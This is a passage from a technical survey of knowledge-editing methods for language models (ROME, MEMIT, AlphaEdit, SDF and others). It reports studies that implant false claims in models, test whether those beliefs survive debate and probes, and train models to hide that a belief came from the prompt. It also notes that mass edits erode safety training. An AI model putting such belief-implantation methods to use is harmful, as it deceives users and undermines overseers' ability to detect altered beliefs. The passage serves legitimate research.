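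They used three kinds of prefix. For the Eiffel Tower, these would be a short Wikipedia summary of Paris, the word "Paris" repeated several times, and the question "Is the Eiffel Tower located in Paris?" The table shows the percentage of their CounterFact prompts on which the old answer returned. All four methods had an efficacy of 100% on the same edits.

| Method (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | Wikipedia summary | Old object repeated | Question about the old fact |
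|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

These figures overstate how often edits fail in this way, because Xie and colleagues kept a test prompt only if it had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select prompts, so the selection can't easily explain why AlphaEdit did worse than ROME with two of the three prefixes.

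To find the cause, Xie and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without the prefix. With the prefix, the vector at the last subject token built up less information about the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer didn't overtake the new one there. Instead, attention heads in later layers added the old answer at the end of the prompt. After a ROME edit, switching off the heads that contributed most lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

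One explanation is that the edit leaves a second copy of the fact in place. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes, and ROME doesn't change those heads. But every prefix contains the old object, so the heads could be copying it from the text. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A useful control would be to put "Rome Rome Rome" before a question to an unedited model and count how often it says the tower is in Rome.

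### Measuring how deeply a model believes a claim

Multi-hop questions and misleading prefixes each test one way in which an edit can be shallow. Slocum and colleagues combined several such tests into a measure of what they call belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

- generality, meaning that the model uses the claim in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant
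- robustness, meaning that the model keeps the claim when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it
- internal representation, meaning that the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

In one study, researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and divided them into four categories by their expected plausibility to the model.

| Category | Example of a false claim | Conflict with what the model knows |
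|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
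| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, each as convincing as possible, and they used the most effective one. For most of the behavioural tests, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact better. They left out answers too ambiguous to classify, so avoiding the subject didn't count as a failure.

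**Generality.** For the claim about baking cakes at 450 °F, the models had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The last task is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from several assumptions, in which the oven temperature matters only because it affects how long the ovens last.

Prompting and SDF both did well. The models used all but the egregious false claims in practical tasks, and they also used the false claims in more distant reasoning. AlphaEdit did badly on all three kinds of task.

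Slocum and colleagues also implanted the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. They then asked both models to estimate the tuition income from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model explained the demand for these programmes by citing a fictional brain-scan study and a fictional hedge fund from the implanted account. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave a sensible estimate without using the claim.

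**Robustness.** The next three tests challenged the claim. In the first, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim in a four-turn conversation.

Prompted models often gave up the claim, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed under pressure. SDF models mostly kept their claims and sometimes cited details from the fictional account to try to persuade the other model. The egregious claims were the main exception. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

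Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the model's belief in the implanted claims, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but still concluded with 450 °F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not reward a model for questioning its own firm beliefs, in which case later training methods could change this result.

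Belief in the false fact did fall substantially when the model appeared to run a web search that returned a full account of the true one. But the unedited model also changed its answers this way, often accepting a false claim after a search that supported it. Text in the prompt can therefore change a model's beliefs whether or not they were edited, which is another reason to want a control for the prefixes that Xie and colleagues used.

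**Internal representation.** Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the 70B model's activations to tell true from false general-knowledge statements unrelated to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted models did well on this test but abandoned the same claims in debate, so passing it is weak evidence of a stable belief.

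A stricter test checked whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It used 20 false and 20 true claims implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, plus 20 facts that hadn't been implanted. Each probe was trained on 59 of these 60 topics and tested on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false claims, whatever the method, but they missed all the SDF claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

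The probe may flag a claim that the model still treats as true. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and one feature in the probe responded to how normal a text seemed. The probe may therefore have detected the style of the training documents.

### What makes a claim easy to implant

How plausible the model found a false claim before training predicted much of SDF's success. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability the model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

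The less plausible claims also needed more varied text. Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training fixed. This had little effect on the more plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, the share of direct questions the model answered in line with it fell from 80% to 50%.

Varied documents also helped the model use a claim in related tasks but hardly changed its answers to direct questions. An evaluation that tested only efficacy and paraphrases would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

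The model could come to believe a claim even from documents labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the egregious claims. When they instead trained the model on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true, it no longer showed belief in the claim once they removed the prompt for the test. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

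### Was AlphaEdit given a fair test?

AlphaEdit is designed to replace one object with another in a short sentence, such as 350 °F with 450 °F. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to rewrite a whole story as short sentences of this kind.

Many of the claims fit this form badly. One was that a 2022 amendment on abortion in Kansas had passed by a surprisingly narrow margin of 52% to 48%. If the rewrite says only "the amendment", the model can't connect it with the other claims. If it includes the full description, the activation at the end of the subject mixes information from all the preceding words, and AlphaEdit attaches the new object to that mixture. A story also produces many edits about the same subject, which interfere with each other because their keys are nearly the same. This probably also happened with MEMIT when Scialanga and colleagues gave it prompts about an edit's consequences.

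Slocum and colleagues tried to improve AlphaEdit's results by wording the edits in different ways, and found that short subjects and objects placed close together worked best. They also tried many rewrites of each claim, but adding more brought no consistent improvement. But they put more effort into SDF, which they developed on Llama 3 70B, a model from the same family as the main test model.

The result is good evidence that AlphaEdit is unsuitable for implanting a detailed story, but weaker evidence about single facts. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT, which belong to the same family of methods, did a good deal of multi-hop reasoning in the chat tests by Ye and colleagues, where each edit was one sentence.

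Even so, the format of the claims probably explains only part of AlphaEdit's failure. Questions in the chat tests name the edited subject, which triggers the edit. A request to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs doesn't mention the temperature for baking cakes, so there is little to trigger an edit that attaches a new value to a subject's name. AlphaEdit is also weak under pressure when the facts are single sentences. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the old answer often returned. A fairer comparison would implant the same one-sentence facts with both methods and then run all the belief-depth tests.

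Slocum and colleagues used activation steering only to examine what SDF had done to a model, not to implant claims. In Qwen3-1.7B, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on ordinary web text. Adding more of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling the synthetic documents, even on unrelated prompts. SDF without the tag or added web pages therefore acts partly like a constant steering vector towards the claim's topic.

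We can only guess how SAKE or MEGA would do on belief depth. Given their high scores on the doubt tests, they might keep the edited belief through a debate, as long as the scope detector classifies each turn as relevant. They would probably do worse on Fermi estimates, because a detector that compares a prompt with paraphrases of the edit is unlikely to switch on for a question about a bakery's budget.

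### One model that believes whatever the prompt states

SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this in Qwen3-8B with the special tag for false facts. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains the model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document follows a tag that states its fact, and the model learns to predict only the document. Afterwards, a user can put a new false fact in the tag, and the model should treat it as something it already knew.

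Training on these documents alone made the model mention the tag too often. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't take the tag as a sign that a fact was false. They also added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers.

The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or the system prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. However, these unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the belief rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

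On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model came close to models trained by SDF on one fact each. On practical tasks, it named the prompt as its source far more often. It also did poorly on facts about events after the knowledge cutoff, although ordinary SDF implanted these most easily. Its earlier training did not cover these events, so it tended to attribute information about them to the prompt.

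The beliefs were also weaker under push-back, when the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The edited model kept the false fact less often than a model trained on it by SDF, but more often than the original model with the fact in its prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A response earned a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the tag or system prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate further, matching ordinary SDF on some tests. It also helped under push-back, but the model still fell short of SDF there.

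The reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so belief rates measured after reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, a model that wrote "the provided facts state that" showed that it was following the prompt. Reinforcement learning penalises that sentence, but the model can get the full reward either by learning to treat the fact as its own knowledge or by still following the prompt without saying so. The 0.86 figure doesn't have this problem because it was measured before reinforcement learning.

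Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to get evidence that they hadn't trained on. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the model's middle layers while it answered. In the original model, these words became much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact. In the prompt-conditioned model, they were about as prominent for a false fact in the tag as for a true one, both before and after reinforcement learning. This makes it less likely that the model was only hiding its source, but the lens can miss doubts that the model represents in some other way. That possibility should be taken seriously because the model was weak under push-back.

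## What happens when many facts are edited

An engineer who has 2,000 facts to correct can edit them together or one after another. In batch editing, the method measures the key and value for every fact on the original model and solves for a single weight change. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights the previous edit produced. Many experiments described as sequential combine the two, such as by applying twenty batches of 100 facts in turn. The distinction matters because a method that handles 10,000 facts in one batch may fail after a few hundred separate edits.

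### Why repeated ROME edits break a model

ROME limits damage to other facts through the matrix $C$, which is computed from Wikipedia text and contains no information about earlier edits. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the calculation for the next edit therefore gives no weight to preserving that change. Each later edit adds some multiple of its own correction to the output for the tower's key. If 1,000 later edits each add 1% of a correction, the total is about a third of one correction when the corrections point in random directions, and ten corrections when they all point the same way.

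The edited weights also grow. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a long series of zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL and tracked the L1 norm of the edited matrix, a measure of size based on the absolute values of its weights. The norm rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. It changed by at most 0.27% in their fine-tuning runs, although weights can change a lot without changing the norm.

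With the original ROME code, a single edit can also make a model collapse, so that it repeats one word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that every long series they tried eventually hit one of these "disabling edits". They traced the problem to a mismatch between the ROME paper and its code. The paper's formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but the code sometimes uses $k_o$, the key from the edit prompt with no text in front of it:

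$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

The collapses probably happen because the denominator can come close to zero when it contains two different keys, which makes the change very large. The denominator is always positive when $k_*$ is in both places. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $C^{-1}k_*$ was $(0.25, 1)$ and the denominator was 1.25. If $k_o$ were $(4, -0.9)$, the denominator would be 0.1, and the same gap would produce a change 12.5 times as large.

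Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli corrected the code to use the averaged key everywhere and called the result r-ROME. They then made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately and then in sequence, and scored them with the probability comparison.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Original code, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
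| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

The original code destroyed the model's performance on four general language tasks almost at once. With r-ROME the model kept these abilities for much longer, although Gupta and colleagues say that they still decline as edits accumulate. The edits did more damage to nearby facts. After 5,000 edits with r-ROME, the right answer to a nearby prompt was on average only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the false one, compared with the 7.3 points that Meng and colleagues measured on unedited GPT-J. Any comparison that runs the original code on a long series of edits measures the effects of this bug as well as those of the method.

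### MEMIT: fitting many facts at once

Meng and colleagues published MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) later in 2022. ROME requires the new key to retrieve its value exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between all the new facts and the old ones. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, and those of $V_1$ their values. MEMIT chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

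$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \big(\text{average of } \lVert \Delta k \rVert^2 \text{ over preserved keys } k\big)$$

The first term measures how far the new facts are from their targets, and the second how much the outputs for other keys change. The solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\big(K_1K_1^T + \lambda C\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $C$ is now the average of $kk^T$ over the preserved keys, and each column of $R$ is the gap between the value that one new key should retrieve and the value it retrieves now. A common choice of $\lambda$ is 15,000, which protects old facts strongly.

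MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, such as layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, so that no single matrix has to make all of it. It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should produce at the end of each subject's name. It then changes layer 4 with an update meant to close a fifth of the gap between that vector and the current one. After running the model again, it changes layer 5 with an update meant to close a quarter of the remaining gap, and it continues this way until layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest.

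### AlphaEdit: writing only in free directions

MEMIT penalises changes to preserved facts but still allows them. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to rule them out. It collects keys for a sample of facts, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia, as the columns of $K_0$. It then finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component. If the columns of $U_0$ are those directions, the matrix $P = U_0U_0^T$ projects any key onto them, and $PK_0 \approx 0$. AlphaEdit allows only changes of the form $\Delta P$, so that

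$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

In two dimensions, suppose that all the preserved keys lie on the horizontal axis. The free direction is then vertical, and $P$ keeps only the vertical part of a key:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

As in the ROME example, let $W$ return every key unchanged, and let the edit make $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$. The gap is $(0,2)$. The change has to produce this gap from the projected key $(0,1)$, which gives

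$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Now $(1,1)$ returns $(1,3)$, and a preserved key such as $(2,0)$ still returns $(2,0)$.

In the same picture, AlphaEdit can't edit a subject whose key lies on the horizontal axis, because that key has no vertical part. It also doesn't protect the output for $(1,1)$ from later edits. A second new fact with the key $(3,1)$ would have to use the vertical direction again, so changing its output would also change the output for $(1,1)$.

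AlphaEdit therefore adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. If the columns of $K_p$ are their keys, it minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta P = R\,K_1^TP\big(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

AlphaEdit protects the sampled facts almost completely in the edited layer, but protects earlier edits only by penalising changes to them. The protection of sampled facts is incomplete because real keys vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit has to let edits use directions in which the keys vary very little. It also doesn't guarantee protection for facts whose keys differ from those in the sample.

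### Two thousand facts in one batch

AlphaEdit loses most of its advantage over MEMIT when all the edits are made in a single batch, where there are no earlier edits to protect. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts at once. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the exact new object in free generation, and the top-1 overlap with the unedited model on unrelated prompts.

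| Method | GPT-2 XL efficacy | Paraphrases | Top-1 overlap | Qwen2.5 7B efficacy | Paraphrases | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.0 | 43.3 | 62.9 | 92.3 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 45.8 | 60.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 38.2 |
| STO | 87.6 | 46.3 | 67.1 | 99.9 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

STO (sparse target optimisation) is their own addition to MEMIT. It starts from a formula for how much the weight changes for two facts, $a$ and $b$, overlap. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the gaps to close, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the keys after multiplication by the inverse matrix, then

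$$\text{overlap of } \Delta_a \text{ and } \Delta_b = (r_a^T r_b)\,(u_a^T u_b)$$

STO penalises the absolute size of every entry of $r$ during the search for the new value. This shrinks the small entries and leaves the large ones almost intact, so two facts tend to share fewer dimensions. On Qwen2.5, it roughly halved the average size of $r_a^Tr_b$.

The results are more convincing than this explanation. Edit $b$ changes the output for fact $a$'s key by $r_b\,(u_b^Tk_a)$, which doesn't depend on $r_a$. Making the gaps perpendicular stops the two changes from adding up in the same direction, but one edit can still change the output for the other fact's key. Smaller changes to unrelated outputs may account for much of the gain.

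### Thousands of edits in sequence

*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared editors on long series of CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, again using the probability comparison. Before editing, the model scored about 8% on efficacy, 11% on paraphrases and 89% on specificity.

| Method | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | Paraphrases | Specificity | Efficacy, 10,000 edits | Paraphrases | Specificity |
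|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 | 94.0 | 84.1 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| EvoEdit | 99.7 | 94.9 | 70.0 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 63.9 |
| GRACE | not reported | not reported | not reported | 7.8 | 10.2 | 89.2 |

A score near 50% in this table is a sign of collapse, because a model that has lost all its knowledge will still give the new object the higher probability of the two about half the time. ROME's 64.4% after 2,000 edits is much closer to total failure than to success. GRACE instead changes too little, and its scores after 10,000 edits are almost the same as the unedited model's.

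EvoEdit modifies AlphaEdit by recalculating the free directions after each batch of edits. It removes from $P$ the directions that the new keys used, so later edits can't write to them. In the two-dimensional example, $P$ would become zero after one edit, and no further edit would be possible. A real layer has thousands of directions, and EvoEdit ignores small components of the new keys, so it runs out of free directions much more slowly.

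The difference is clearest for old edits. Lyu and colleagues tested the first 100 facts again after 2,000 single edits. Accuracy on the edit prompts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit but only 2% with EvoEdit. They also tracked the model's scores on sentiment classification, paraphrase detection, inference and general knowledge. These scores collapsed after about 400 edits with ROME and 800 with MEMIT. They declined noticeably on two of the four tasks with AlphaEdit and stayed fairly stable with EvoEdit.

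Independent results partly support AlphaEdit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the official code with 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and closely matched the published scores for efficacy, paraphrases and specificity. On GPT-2 XL, they got 99.5%, 94.6% and 66.1% respectively. They then continued to 10,000 edits. This table shows efficacy.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
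|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain if damage accumulates with every edit, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The recovery casts some doubt on the figures for 5,000 edits. The 10,000-edit figure for Llama 3 8B looks more reliable because Lyu and colleagues got 66.8%.

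Llama 3 8B's general abilities declined the most. Its F1 score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU after 10,000 edits, and from over 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Most of this damage came after about 5,000 edits, along with a sharp drop on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Correcting facts on this scale could therefore weaken a model's safety training, even if none of the edits target it.

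Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models generated incoherent text. Fixing a likely fault in the generation code improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained poor. They couldn't tell whether the remaining problem came from the code or from AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit also largely failed on two newer models. Its efficacy was 45% on Gemma 2 2B, possibly because that model rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which the edit's calculation doesn't account for. Its efficacy was 49% on Phi-3 3.8B, but the unedited model already scored 46% and barely distinguished true objects from false ones in this test.

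### Stricter scoring and reasoning ability

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let the edited models write their own answers and had Qwen2.5 72B judge them. After AlphaEdit had applied all the zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model gave the new answer to 69.5% of edit prompts and 55.5% of paraphrases, but scored only 8.6% on questions that required reasoning from the edit. ROME and MEND scored nearly zero on every measure.

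They also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tested it on mathematics. After 10 ROME edits its average accuracy had dropped by less than 3 points, but after 100 it was close to zero. MEND reduced it to zero within 10 edits. AlphaEdit did almost no damage in 100 edits and slightly improved some scores. This result does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core capabilities, though in the other tests AlphaEdit broke down only after far more than 100 edits.

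Ren and colleagues' theory is that a model's activations vary very little in some directions, so even a small edit can be large compared with the normal variation there. If $c$ is the change that an edit causes along one direction, and $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the activations along it in a sample of $n$ texts, the relative change is

$$\frac{|c|}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c|}{\sigma}$$

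Over a long series of edits, this ratio rose as the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT fell, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96 respectively. But any quantity that grows with the number of edits would show a similar correlation with their accuracy. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

### Why a batch survives where a sequence fails

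Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation, based on how far the weights can move. Suppose that no key and no gap exceeds a fixed size. If each edit is computed without accounting for the earlier ones, every edit can add the same amount, so the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$.

Some methods add the keys of earlier edits to the matrix they invert, as AlphaEdit does with $K_p$. That matrix grows roughly in proportion to $t$, so edit number $t$ can add at most about $c/t$ for some constant $c$. The total is then at most

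$$c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t}\right) \approx c\log t$$

which grows slowly but without limit. In a batch, the method divides a sum of $t$ terms by a matrix that has also grown $t$-fold, so the total change stays below a constant.

These limits no longer hold close to collapse, because ordinary sequential editing measures new keys and gaps on a model whose weights have already grown. When Liu and colleagues added the keys of earlier edits to MEMIT, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on sentiment classification fell. Their own sequential update avoids this by taking every key and value from the original model:

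$$W_{t+1} = W_t + \lambda_1\,(v_{t+1} - W_tk_{t+1})\,k_{t+1}^T A_{t+1}^{-1}$$

Here $A_{t+1}$ is a weighted sum of $kk^T$ over the preserved keys and the keys of all the edits so far. An engineer has to store $A$ and the original weights, but not the past edits. The result equals a batch edit only if the method changes one layer or treats each layer independently. Standard MEMIT does not meet this condition, because a change to layer 4 alters the keys of layer 5.

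This version of MEMIT was tested on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time. An edit counted as successful only if the new object was the most probable answer.

| Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | MMLU | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

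The model's general abilities hardly changed, but its specificity was very low from the start. A strict scoring rule may be part of the reason, since specificity on zsRE was about 38%.

Batch size also helps explain why studies report different breaking points for AlphaEdit. Liu and colleagues saw it fail after about 2,000 edits, while Suresh and Hariharan saw it fail somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000. Liu and colleagues' 2,000 edits each changed the weights separately, whereas 5,000 edits in batches of 100 require only 50 weight changes.

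### Many edits with gated steering

Steering methods such as SAKE and MEGA store each edit's map separately and leave the model's weights unchanged, so later edits can't overwrite earlier ones. When no detector accepts a prompt, the model computes exactly what it did before any editing, so its general abilities can suffer only when a detector wrongly accepts a prompt.

Such mistakes become more likely with every edit. Suppose that each detector wrongly accepts one unrelated prompt in 1,000, independently of the others. Ten edits would then disturb about 1% of unrelated prompts, but 1,000 edits would disturb

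$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, which would lower this figure. But the system must also choose between edits when several detectors accept a prompt. If one edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location and another its height, a question about the tower may be close to both, and a question that asks for both facts needs two maps. The main tests of SAKE and MEGA didn't measure any of this, because they involved only one edit at a time.

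*ALOE* comes closer. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, add a separate gated vector for every edit to the output of one MLP layer:

$$\text{output} = Wk + \sum_i g_i(k)\,u_i$$

The vector $u_i$ carries the new fact, and the gate $g_i(k)$ opens when the direction of $k$ is close enough to a learned address for edit $i$. Unlike ROME's gate, this one is exactly zero below a threshold. The addresses were learned from paraphrases, unrelated prompts and questions about a different relation of the same subject. With 16 options for the same subject, matching with the learned addresses was correct 86% of the time, compared with 31% for raw activations.

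Between 839 and 1,301 edits were fitted at once in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Across three benchmarks, 95.5% to 99.9% of edits worked on the edit prompt, and 98.1% to 100% of answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. But only 22% to 47% of paraphrases produced the new answer. On a sample of CounterFact edits, the correct gate's average opening was 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for paraphrases, so most paraphrases didn't trigger the edit.

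The good specificity is largely due to the thresholds. When Li and colleagues left out the step that sets them, the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell by 96.5 percentage points with only 256 edits. Without well-set thresholds, at least one gate seems to open on almost any prompt.

AlphaEdit showed the opposite trade-off on CounterFact with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scoring 81% on paraphrases but only 33% on unrelated prompts. The comparison probably favours ALOE because it fitted all its edits together. MEMIT must have made its edits in sequence, since its efficacy of 5.6% on Llama 2 7B is far below its usual batch results.

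With 2,000 edits in place, Yu and colleagues' gated method, ORE, succeeded on most paraphrases, although its scores aren't directly comparable with ALOE's. Li and colleagues didn't test whether editing damages general abilities. Their results on unrelated prompts suggest that the damage would be small, but those prompts are short factual questions. A long conversation or a computer program contains thousands of tokens, and any of the gates could open by mistake at each one.

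## How long an edit lasts, how it is undone and what it costs

Developers often edit a model and then fine-tune it for another purpose, such as following instructions. This later training can erase many of the edits, even if nothing in the new data contradicts them.

### Edited facts after further training

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model learned in its original training. They replaced 50 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly with high confidence, using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, or MALMEN, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. They edited ten facts at a time with MEMIT and one at a time with the other methods.

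They then fine-tuned each edited model on web text, other CounterFact facts, film reviews labelled by sentiment, or instructions with answers. They removed training texts that shared keywords with the edits, to avoid contradicting them. They counted an edit as surviving if the first meaningful word of the model's answer was still the new object.

ROME and MEMIT edits survived least often after further training on web text, reviews or instructions. But ROME's edits lasted best when the further training used other CounterFact facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties an edit to the format of its prompt, so training on the same format damages the edit less.

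They also trained edited versions of Llama 3 8B on 100,000 instructions. Afterwards, 37.4% of ROME's edits survived, compared with 63.4% for fine-tuning and 81.5% for MALMEN. The models' original knowledge seems to have withstood this training better than even MALMEN's edits. Their score on a set of unedited facts fell from 100% to about 80% during editing, but was still about 82% after the training. MALMEN's lead over ROME may be partly due to which layers they changed, since MALMEN changed the last six and ROME changed layer 6.

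An edit can be lost even if the new answer starts with a high probability. GPT-2 XL originally gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% after "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by". ROME made "Apple" 99.2% likely, but this fell to 29.7% before the model had finished half a pass through the web text, and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. "Intel" then ranked first and "Microsoft" did not return to the top three, so the model lost the edit without recovering the old fact.

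*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested larger sets of edits in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and later training. It used the editors MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND but not ROME. The table shows efficacy for 1,000 zsRE edits before and after training on commonsense questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

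| Model and editor | Before training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

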